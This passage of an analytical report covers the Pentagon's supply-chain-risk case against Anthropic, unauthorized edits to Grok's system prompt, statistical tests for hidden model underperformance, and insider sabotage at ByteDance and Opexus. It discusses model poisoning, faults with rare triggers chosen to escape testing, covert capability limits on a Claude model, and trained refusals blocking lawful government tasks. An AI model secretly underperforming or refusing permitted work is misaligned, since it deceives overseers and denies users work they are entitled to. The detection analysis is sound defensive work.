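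Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who later formed the majority in Washington, seemed to share some of this worry when they heard the case in May. Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the Pentagon's side, made the argument most carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier that stays in a critical role while reserving control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they have.

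The Pentagon's case combines several different possibilities: Anthropic might withdraw, a guardrail might misfire, an executive might order a secret change to the model, or an employee might make one without orders. Michael raised the last of these in the interview, when he worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model". Poisoning means tampering with a model during training so that it later behaves in ways its user does not expect. A lone developer who did this would be an insider threat in the ordinary sense, like Clark, the invented engineer who planted a fault. But in Michael's memo and the government's court papers, the threat is Anthropic itself, acting on its policies, and the rogue developer is mostly absent.

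The Pentagon also pointed to the foreign nationals who work at Anthropic, on the theory that a foreign government could recruit or pressure some of them. Intelligence services do recruit people this way, so the concern is reasonable in general, but it is a weak reason to single out Anthropic because AI developers commonly hire from abroad. Lin found that the only factor unique to Anthropic on which the government still relied was a lack of "trust". The number of foreign employees also does not show who can change a model's weights, which a security officer would need to know.

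### No remote switch

Anthropic answered the memo with sworn statements from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The court relied on their testimony to find that, on closed networks, Anthropic has no remote switch or login and a delivered model is static, which rules out "drift". Before each model enters service, cloud providers and the Pentagon test it with prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and with human responses. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests.

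The government offered no evidence against any of this, and its account of the danger changed. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he wrote only about the risk in model updates. By the summer government lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". Their concern was now that Anthropic would deliver a poisoned new version. They conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon had audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

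This is strong evidence against a mid-battle shutdown. It comes from Anthropic's own executives, but they gave it under oath, and the Pentagon, which runs the systems, had the opportunity to contradict them. The evidence on testing is weaker. Lin found that the government had given no reason to think its tests would miss a flaw. That settles the point between the parties, but it does not establish that the tests would catch a fault designed to escape them. Testers find problems in the situations they think to try. How much a customer can learn from statistical tests of a delivered model is a separate technical question.

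### Restrictions that arrive with the model

A static model also does not address the concern the D.C. Circuit relied on. Writing for the majority in No. 26-1049, Katsas cited Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude that prevent the model from performing tasks". He noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom. According to Katsas, such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended".

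A supplier can influence a model after delivery without having access to it. Training sets the model's weights, and the weights determine which requests it will decline. The model therefore declines the same requests on the closed network, without any signal from the developer.

Anthropic's own evidence strengthens this argument. The company has to replace Claude rather than patch it, so it trains each new version afresh and again chooses the principles and the data. A customer that has tested one version therefore knows only a limited amount about the next. It could keep the old version, but models improve so quickly that an army would soon be using an inferior one.

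Lin also considered future models but reached a different conclusion. The Pentagon controls when a new version goes into service, so it can test the model first and reject it. She saw no emergency that could justify acting before giving Anthropic a hearing. Her point about timing and Katsas's point about training are both sound. They conflict less than the outcomes suggest, because future models can pose a real risk that isn't urgent.

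Katsas's reasoning is weakened, however, by a difference between the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude and the two prohibitions that caused the dispute. One of his examples of a trained restriction is a block on making biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare were contract terms, which Anthropic could not enforce through the model. The clearest documented refusal of a government user, at the CDC, involved the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov. A model trained to respect privacy might still refuse a lawful surveillance task without anyone at Anthropic having specifically instructed it to. That possibility is a fair reason to test for such refusals, but a much weaker reason to think that the company would add hidden ones.

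### "Sabotage", "manipulate" and "deny"

The case in Washington depended on how the 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk. Such a risk exists when "any person" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product's design, production or operation. The person must do this "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function or use. The definition therefore requires both an act on the product and an effect on how it works.

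Nobody said that Anthropic had extracted data or introduced a malicious function, so the case depended on the words "manipulate" and "deny". Katsas gave both a neutral meaning, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains restrictions into the model, and it denies a function when Claude then declines a task. Motive is irrelevant on this reading because the question is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

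The statute's text gives Katsas some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item on the list, and it wrote "any person" rather than "enemy". There is also a practical argument for ignoring motive, since soldiers whose software refuses an order are in the same trouble whether a saboteur or a conscientious engineer caused the refusal. Motive is also hard to prove, so a law that required proof of malice might protect the government only after the damage was done.

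But the neutral meanings cover a great deal. Every software developer skillfully arranges its product, and most products decline to do something. A mapping program that stops working once a fiftieth user logs in would fit the definition. Further conditions keep the law from reaching that program. The head of the agency must find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Courts defer heavily to the Pentagon on those judgments, and Anthropic's rehearing petition accordingly complains of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

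Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this issue. At the hearing in May she had already said, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent she read "manipulate" in the company of "sabotage" and the other items on the list, and she drew on the law's legislative history. She concluded that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The majority's definition, she warned, makes any contractor that is willing and able to enforce a limit "not only a risk but a certainty". (CCIA, a technology trade association, joined a brief for Anthropic, so its commentary is partisan, though it quotes both opinions at length.)

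In California, Lin was interpreting the older law, whose wording was easier to work with. It concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. "Subvert" is much harder to read neutrally than "manipulate", and an American supplier with a Top Secret clearance does not easily fit the word "adversary". Lin held that the law is aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms".

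| Question | 2011 act, Judge Lin | 2018 law, Judge Katsas | 2018 law, Judge Henderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | An adversary | Any person | A person acting subversively |
| Is deception necessary? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can an openly stated limit on use count? | No | Yes, if the product itself enforces it | No |
| Would a fault that an employee secretly planted count? | Probably, if the employee is an adversary | Yes | Yes |

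The two laws differ in wording, so both rulings could be correct about what the statutes mean, but they contradict each other on why the government acted. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, in violation of the First Amendment. Katsas found that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas, since Anthropic could apparently have ended the threat by signing. In April all three judges, including Henderson, had said that Anthropic's refusal prompted the determination, in an order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The measures themselves support Lin, because extending a ban to agencies with no part in warfare does nothing to keep a poisoned model out of a weapons system. Hegseth also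 introduced his order by accusing Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Lin was considering a wider set of measures than Katsas, whose case concerned only the exclusion under the 2018 law.

She also found serious faults in the procedure. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and he finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result. The file contains no discussion of milder measures. Someone investigating a suspected insider would not normally let the suspect's opponent in a dispute write the assessment, and the same caution should apply to a company.

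### An open limit and a hidden fault

In the examples of Adams, Baker and Clark, disclosure and intent distinguished refusal from sabotage. By those tests, Anthropic's stance was open refusal. The Pentagon knew about both prohibitions, had accepted them for as long as it had used Claude, and received the product that Anthropic had described. Under the Katsas reading, neither disclosure nor intent matters, so a limit that a supplier writes into its contract and builds into its model can fall under the same definition as a fault that someone hides in the model.

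Some refusals still fall outside the ruling. Adams only asked for a transfer, so she manipulated no product. A company that turns down a contract altogether also manipulates no product, so it is not exposed to designation, and Thayer considers that refusal legitimate too. The majority's definition does cover a refusal built into the product, so a developer that sells the Pentagon a model it has trained to decline certain tasks is exposed to designation.

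An engineer who does that training is carrying out her employer's published policy with approval, but her work may be what makes the company a supply-chain risk. The 2018 law excludes suppliers and their products but does not punish individuals, and a designation is not a finding that any employee did something wrong. An employer that responded by investigating its safety team would be treating authorized work as misconduct.

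A company's policy and an employee's secret act call for different defenses. Anthropic's executives decided the policy, announced it and defended it by email for three months. A customer that dislikes such a policy can negotiate or leave. An employee who poisons a model deceives both the employer and the customer, and neither can negotiate over a change it does not know about. The useful defenses are internal: limits on who can alter training data and weights, approval of changes by a second person, and records of who did what. These are the kind of less intrusive measures the statute tells officials to consider, and the Pentagon could have asked Anthropic for evidence of them.

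Excluding Anthropic also leaves the Pentagon exposed to rogue developers, because its business moves to other firms with developers of their own. Lin remarked that many defense technology vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update if they wanted to. Employees of Google and OpenAI, two of the obvious replacements, had signed letters and a court brief supporting Anthropic. Signing does not make any of them a saboteur, but an official who took Anthropic's open objections as a warning of sabotage would have to worry about the replacements too.

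The government did not act consistently on its fear of sabotage. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers told Lin's court that the designation under the older law would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general license, to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could forbid such use by other means, but a tampered model could put faults into the code it writes, so anyone who really expected tampering would want to block this use first. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and White House officials were discussing further collaboration with Amodei.

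### Pressure on a reluctant supplier

Hegseth's two threats rested on opposite views of Anthropic. He would have had to treat Claude as essential to national security to use the Defense Production Act, but he had to treat it as a danger to national security to designate the company. Lin took the contradiction as evidence that the stated fear was not genuine. A more charitable reading is that the Pentagon thought Claude indispensable and its maker unreliable, which would worry a military customer. However, this does not explain why officials would want to force an unreliable maker to produce more.

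An order under the Defense Production Act could also have made covert resistance more likely, because it would have stopped Anthropic from openly refusing the work. Its engineers could still have resigned, but those who stayed would have been building, under orders, a product that their employer had publicly called unsafe for some of its uses. They would have been far freer than the workers the wartime sabotage manual was written for, and there is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic considered sabotage. Even so, a customer worried about poisoned models should prefer suppliers that can openly refuse work.

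Anthropic's signature would not have given the Pentagon the assurance it wanted either. The Pentagon's lawyers told Lin that, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon, Anthropic could still "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral judgments. She took this as a concession that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have removed the supposed risk. An "any lawful use" clause governs what the customer may do with a model, but guarding against tampering by the supplier takes testing and controls on the people who build the model.

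The measures still put severe pressure on Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and it estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Other suppliers might well conclude that they should accept the Pentagon's terms, or that their executives should not ask how the military uses their products. If they stop asking, the Pentagon will hear fewer objections and learn less about which suppliers have them. The Pentagon always had the simpler option of ending its contracts with Anthropic and buying from someone else. Amodei had offered to help with that, and Lin's ruling still allowed it.

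## Unauthorized changes to xAI's Grok, and how a customer could detect hidden underperformance

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has twice blamed politically slanted answers from its chatbot Grok on changes that it had not approved. Both changes, in February and May 2025, were to the system prompt. Neither targeted a government customer, and neither looks like an attempt to make Grok worse at its job. They are still rare public evidence of what happens when an insider alters a working model, and of who notices.

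### Two edits to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, within days of Grok 3's release, an X user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of its system prompt, according to VentureBeat. One line told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI let users read Grok's prompts, so others could check the claim. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the claim. He said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. The restriction was brief, though its exact duration is unclear.

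Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. In replies that eWeek collected, Babuschkin said the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the line would help. He also said that code reviewers had missed the change.

The second edit was much more conspicuous. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to an xAI statement quoted by IT-Online. For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when people had asked about something else. xAI said the change had circumvented its review process for prompt changes but, as Neowin (2025) noted, did not say who made it.

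xAI announced three fixes, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and invite comments on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without a review. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

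In February, reviewers missed a bad line in Grok's prompt, and in May someone bypassed review. Extra checks help stop people from bypassing review, but a reviewer who sees nothing wrong with a line will still approve it. Publishing the prompt helps catch such lines, because outsiders may object to ones that xAI's staff would approve.

Checking a published system prompt only works if it is the prompt in use. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic material, and xAI partly blamed a line in Grok's system prompt that told it not to worry about offending people. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. A customer who relied on the public copy would not have seen it. Willison urged xAI to update the public copy automatically, since its manual process was clearly inadequate.

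xAI did not name the employee behind the February incident. For the May incident, it gave neither a name nor a motive and did not say how the person got around the review. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that people had long asked whether Musk or his lieutenants were meddling with Grok's answers for political reasons. Almost everything known about who acted comes from xAI, which has an incentive to blame one employee rather than its own management.

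If Babuschkin's account is right, the February employee was trying to protect the company. That motive doesn't fit open refusal, covert frustration or sabotage, and a security team looking for disgruntled staff would have had no reason to investigate this person.

### Grok's government customers

The Pentagon became an xAI customer two months after the May incident, in the same month as the antisemitic posts. It gave xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, made Grok available to any agency for 42 cents. The offer runs until March 2027 and includes dedicated xAI engineers to help agencies set up the models (GSA, 2025).

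The military's use of Grok then grew quickly. xAI accepted the "any lawful use" term that Anthropic refused, and in February 2026 reached a deal for classified systems. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Used In US Military Operations Against Iran* (Rana, 2026) reports that a June court filing revealed the Pentagon's use of Grok in Project Maven and in operations against Iran. On August 31, Grok became available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal, with clearance for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon built the portal for more than 3 million people (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

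People inside and outside the government raised concerns about federal use of Grok. Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025) repeated a coalition's request that the White House budget office suspend Grok across federal agencies. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that a classified National Security Agency review in November 2024 found security concerns particular to Grok. A GSA team also warned its superiors about Grok's safety. People who reviewed Grok for the government said it was more susceptible to data poisoning than other models. The Pentagon's head of responsible AI, whose team had circulated similar warnings, resigned partly because he believed safety had become an afterthought.

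GSA replied that it had evaluated Grok rigorously and would keep to its schedule, and a Pentagon spokesman said the department was excited to have xAI on board. In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual test and evaluation process. Her letter contains ten questions on subjects from leaks to data poisoning (Warren, 2026). She did not ask who at xAI can edit Grok's instructions, although that was the weakness xAI had admitted.

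The contracts might answer that question, but the public has seen little of them. The Intercept sued for more than 400 pages of records on the four 2025 deals and received many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the government had not handed over xAI's terms for classified use by September 2026.

### Fewer people to notice

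Outsiders caught both changes to Grok because the evidence was public. In February they could read the prompt, and in May they could see Grok's replies on a social network with millions of users. An analyst on a classified network can't post a screenshot to ask whether anyone else has the same problem, and the developer may not be able to see the model's answers.

A government employee using Grok may also have few colleagues to compare results with. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) found that only three of the more than 400 federal AI uses with a named vendor in 2025 records involved Grok. Those records exclude the Pentagon, but a source there told Reuters that many staff preferred rival tools.

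The type of fault affects detection as much as the number of users does. Anyone who asks about baseball and gets an answer about South Africa knows that something is wrong, but covert frustration would make answers only a little worse. If Baker's poor training examples cause the agency's model to rank an important file near the bottom, the analyst never opens it and has no reason to report a problem.

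There is no well-known public case of AI staff secretly making a government customer's model worse, though a customer that discovered one would have reasons not to disclose it.

The closest parallel is a policy that Anthropic published when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's 319-page system card, a safety disclosure document, stated that the model would give weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI. Users would not know when this happened. Critics called the policy secret sabotage. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologized within about a day and said it would make the limits visible.

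The episode makes the Pentagon's fear of hidden limits somewhat more credible, because Anthropic had built one and defended it, although no employee had gone rogue and the people affected were AI researchers and developers. It also shows that such a limit would be hard to find from the outside. The critics learned about this one from Anthropic's own document. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so a tester sending random requests would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once.

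### How many tests a customer needs

A government customer can run an acceptance test by giving the model tasks with known answers before putting it into service. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that proper testing takes much longer than the four 2025 Pentagon contracts allowed, and that the Pentagon had halved its main testing office. GSA's chief AI officer told FedScoop that his agency had built its own method for attacking models to find their weaknesses. In July, Warren (2026) asked what tests the Pentagon uses to compare models from different suppliers.

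Suppose the agency's current model succeeds at 95% of its tasks and the next version succeeds at only 90%. That doubles the failures, but a small test could easily miss it, because chance alone can move the score by several points. The agency first has to decide what error rates it will accept. A common choice is a 5% significance level, meaning that two equally good versions will look different in 5 tests out of 100, and 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real drop of this size 4 times out of 5.

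The standard formula uses the multipliers 1.96 for the 5% and 0.842 for the 80%, along with the average success rate of 0.925:

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.925 × 0.075) + 0.842 × √(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 435

The customer therefore needs about 435 tasks for each version. Smaller drops require many more tasks to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a drop from 95% to 94% takes about 8,200 tasks per version.

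Testing costs less if both versions get the same tasks. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt a test from 1947 that ignores every task on which the two versions agree. If the versions are equally good, each should do better on about half of the remaining tasks. Suppose they differ on 35 out of 500 tasks, and the new version fails 30 that the old one got right but gets 5 right that the old one failed. Chance alone would produce a result at least that bad for the new version about once in 90,000 tries. With this method, Kübler and colleagues could confidently identify falls in accuracy of as little as 0.3%.

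A fault that appears only on rare inputs is harder to detect because it hardly changes the average. If one input in 10,000 triggers it, the chance that *n* random tests all miss it is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 30,000 tests.

| What the customer wants to detect | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| A fall from 95% to 90%, with different tasks for each version | About 435 per version |
| The same fall, with the same tasks for both versions, if 7 results in 100 change | About 220 |
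| A fall from 95% to 94%, with different tasks for each version | About 8,200 per version |
| A fault on one input in 10,000, with a 95% chance of seeing it once | About 30,000 |

Even 30,000 tests may not be enough to detect hidden underperformance. A model that succeeds 95% of the time will fail about 1,500 of them, so the one failure that matters would be hard to pick out. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each answer, checking all 30,000 takes 2,500 hours. Someone who planted a fault could also choose a trigger that random testing would almost never produce.

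Daily use exposes rare faults better than testing does, if someone looks for them. By May 2026 the Pentagon said that 1.3 million of its staff had entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. A fault that affects one prompt in 10,000 would appear about a thousand times in 10 million prompts. A small intelligence unit, with far fewer prompts, might not see the fault for years, and could well see it first during an operation.

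Hosted services also need repeated tests, because the supplier's staff can change the model after the customer has accepted it. The May change to Grok lasted only hours, so a monthly test would probably have missed it. But weekly tests at the 5% significance level will produce two or three false alarms a year.

Customers can also check whether they are still getting the same model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies models by asking about obscure facts, since each model makes its own repeatable mistakes. It flagged 7 of the 28 services it audited as inconsistent with the models they advertised, and a check on GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents. However, *AgentProv* (2026) warns that checks based on a model's text can wrongly flag an honest supplier just because its system prompt differs from the reference copy's. A match also doesn't show that the model performed well when it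 was first delivered.

### Why a low score does not reveal intent

A fall in performance that passes every statistical test proves only that the model got worse, which can happen for many innocent reasons. Kübler and colleagues note that the same model can answer differently depending on the hardware it runs on and which other requests the computer is handling. They cite earlier work in which changes that should have made no difference moved the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%.

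Suppliers also provide worse service for ordinary commercial reasons. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes providers that switch to a smaller or compressed model without telling the customer, either to save money or to cope with heavy demand. The customer gets less than it paid for, which may be a breach of contract, but this can happen without any employee having a view about the customer.

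Safeguards can lower a model's benchmark score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions under normal scoring, but 56% when refusals counted as failures. Anthropic had announced the safeguards behind those refusals, but an agency that saw only the lower score might suspect that someone had deliberately weakened the model.

A good score can also hide underperformance, because models are improving fast. If an upgrade without tampering would have raised the agency's success rate from 90% to 96%, and Baker's raises it to 93%, the test still shows an improvement.

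If a model's performance falls, the customer can narrow down the cause by rerunning the failed tasks, separating refusals from wrong answers, and asking whether the supplier's commercial version shows the same fall. A decline that affects everyone suggests a general cause, so a decline only on one agency's work is more suspicious. Even then, that agency's files may simply be harder or unlike anything in the training data.

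Beyond that, the customer needs the developer's records of who changed what and when, which no test of the finished model can supply. Even good records don't establish why someone made a change. xAI could apparently trace the February edit to one employee, and it had the exact line the employee added, but its explanation of the motive still depended on what the employee said and on Babuschkin's willingness to believe it.

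## Deliberate sabotage at ByteDance and at a US government contractor

xAI never publicly accused anyone of trying to damage Grok. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, did accuse an intern of deliberately damaging its AI research, and US courts have convicted twin brothers over the destruction of government databases at a software contractor called Opexus. Both cases look more like Clark, who planted a fault, than like Baker, who quietly held back better work. Neither was a protest against a government customer, so they help to explain how sabotage happens but cannot settle whether military contracts provoke it.

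### An intern at ByteDance

ByteDance says that Tian Keyu, a doctoral intern on its commercialization technology team, tampered with code in a model training project in June and July 2024. The company attributed the tampering to his dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The resource at issue was probably computing power, which is usually the scarce resource in AI research.

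ByteDance dismissed him in August without announcing it. In October, after rumors of an attack on its models spread on Chinese social media, the company responded that it had already fired someone for "maliciously interfering" with a training task, according to the South China Morning Post.

Estimates of the damage differ widely. Fortune (2024) describes posts that put it at up to $10 million and alleged that a trainee had effectively planted a virus in the company's training system. According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*, ByteDance rejected rumors that it had lost millions of dollars and that thousands of processors were affected. It said Tian disrupted one research project and did no harm to official projects or the rest of the business. ByteDance had good reason to play the incident down, and the anonymous posters could exaggerate it without consequence,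 so neither account deserves much trust.

ByteDance has not explained publicly how it traced the interference to Tian. Some of the posts alleged that he sat in meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless". If so, his colleagues spent part of the summer looking for a technical fault while he knew the real cause. They could plausibly have made that mistake, because large training runs often fail for innocent reasons such as broken chips and software bugs. Sabotage can be hidden among these common errors, as the wartime sabotage manual advised.

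A Beijing district court accepted ByteDance's lawsuit against Tian in November 2024, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. The company asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan for expenses, and a public apology. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) notes that Chinese companies often sue employees but rarely sue interns or seek this much money. The size of the claim suggests either that the damage was more than trivial or that ByteDance wanted to make an example of him. Chinese media reported that Tian denied responsibility. No judgment appears to have become public, so ByteDance's account is still an allegation.

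Within weeks of the lawsuit, NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, gave an award to a paper on image generation that Tian had co-written. Xu (2024) reports in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award* that the paper came from ByteDance's commercial technology department and Peking University. A manager who expected trouble from weak or idle staff would have had no reason to suspect Tian.

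### The background check at Opexus

Opexus, based in Washington, supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosts data for some of them. Agencies use its products to manage audits, investigations and requests for government records. Opexus hired Muneeb Akhter as an engineer in October 2023 and his twin brother Sohaib in March 2024.

Both men had served prison sentences for hacking. In 2015 they pleaded guilty to conspiring to break into a government computer, among other crimes. Sohaib, then a contractor at the State Department, had taken passport and visa records, including those of a federal agent who was investigating him. Muneeb had stolen thousands of credit card numbers from a cosmetics company. The U.S. Department of Justice announced sentences of 39 months for Muneeb and 24 months for Sohaib.

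Opexus checked the brothers' backgrounds, but only for the previous seven years, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*. The guilty pleas were more than eight years old when Muneeb joined. Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years, which would have found both brothers' pleas when it hired them but would miss them if the brothers applied today. A web search for either name would have turned up the convictions at any time.

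A customer identified the brothers as insider threats before Opexus did. *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation republished by Claims Journal, describes how Opexus asked Sohaib to work with the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The job involved sensitive financial data, so the FDIC required its own background check. Its officials learned of the brothers' records and warned Opexus's security chief that the two were insider threats. By then Muneeb had worked at Opexus for about 16 months. Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus had hired him on the understanding that he would get certain security clearances, and that the company kept moving him between tasks because they never came.

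Evidence at Sohaib's trial indicated that the brothers were misusing their access before anyone threatened their jobs, so revenge for being fired doesn't explain everything they did. On February 1, 2025, Muneeb asked his brother for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles job discrimination. Sohaib looked it up in a database that Opexus maintained, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, and someone then used the password to get into the complainant's email. Muneeb also stole about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network and used some of them to enrich himself.

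### An hour with one account open

Opexus fired both brothers in the same video meeting on February 18, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company disabled Sohaib's accounts at about 4:50 p.m. but left Muneeb's access in place. Sohaib tried to log in five minutes later and failed, but Muneeb was still connected and told him so.

Muneeb deleted the first database at 4:56. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96, roughly one every 35 seconds. The databases held sensitive investigative files and records requests from many agencies, and the Department of Homeland Security was using one of them at the time. Half an hour after the deletions ended, he copied 1,805 Equal Employment Opportunity Commission files to a portable drive. Prosecutors say the brothers got help from an AI tool when they did not know how to do something.

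The security firm Mandiant, which investigated the breach within days, counted more than 30 deleted databases and concluded that Muneeb had started while he was still in the meeting. The prosecutors' later count is probably more complete, but their disagreement with Mandiant over timing matters more for designing a dismissal procedure. If Mandiant was right, closing his account at the end of the meeting would have been too late.

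The brothers also kept equipment. On February 20, Muneeb tried at least three times to get into a Department of Homeland Security laptop. The next day, an accomplice wiped both brothers' company laptops. When Muneeb drove to Texas on February 24, he took an identity card issued by a government agency.

Several agencies then had to tell members of the public that their records requests from a four-day period had disappeared. The outage at the Export-Import Bank lasted a month. Opexus told customers in one email that it had no evidence the brothers had taken sensitive information, although Mandiant found that Muneeb's account had copied the 1,805 files. Analysts at one affected agency said this contradiction raised serious concerns about the company's honesty. Much like Grok's users, the agencies got most of their information about the incident from the supplier whose controls had failed.

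On the day of the firing, Sohaib emailed dozens of federal employees. He warned them that Opexus let people without clearances work on their data, and that everyone used the same username and password to reach the databases. Taken alone, the email was close to whistleblowing. He was obviously angry, but at least part of the warning was true, since he himself lacked the clearances he needed. The FBI widened its inquiry to examine his claims. A security team in this position has to investigate the warning and the damage separately, and not dismiss the warning because of who sent it.

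A grand jury indicted the brothers in November 2025. On April 15, 2026, both signed plea agreements, and the judge accepted Muneeb's guilty plea to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. Near the end of the judge's questions, Sohaib said he was not pleading guilty by his own choice. He then chose to represent himself. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026) let prosecutors show the jury the statement of facts he had signed, because the plea agreement took effect when he signed it. On May 7, the jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. He faces up to 21 years in prison.

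The court originally scheduled Sohaib's sentencing for September 9. *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, a U.S. Department of Justice notice for victims last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on December 16, 2026, but does not specify which brother it is for. No sentence has been reported for either man.

### Closing every way back in

Opexus conceded that it had mishandled the dismissals, and it retrained its human resources staff. An employer should cut off a person's access before it tells them they are fired, or at the same moment. Opexus did this for one brother but forgot to do it for the other, even though it was firing both because of a warning that they were insider threats.

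Disabling a fired employee's account may not be enough. Maxwell Schultz, who attacked a company's systems after it fired him, got in through another employee's account. Investigators looked into that account's owner first, according to Insurance Journal's *Ohio Man Sentenced for Causing $860K in Computer Fraud Losses* (2026). If Sohaib was right that Opexus staff shared a database password, closing Muneeb's account would have left the company with the same weakness. An employer that uses shared passwords has to change them every time someone leaves.

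A saboteur can also act before losing access. Mittesh Das, a contractor who worked on a US Army payroll system, learned in 2014 that the work was going to another company. ITPro's *IT contractor guilty of interfering with US Army database* reports that he left behind destructive code, which took effect days after his departure and delayed reservists' pay by 17 days on average. Prompt removal of his access could not have prevented that. The new contractor needed to review his recent changes, and the Army needed backups that he could not reach.

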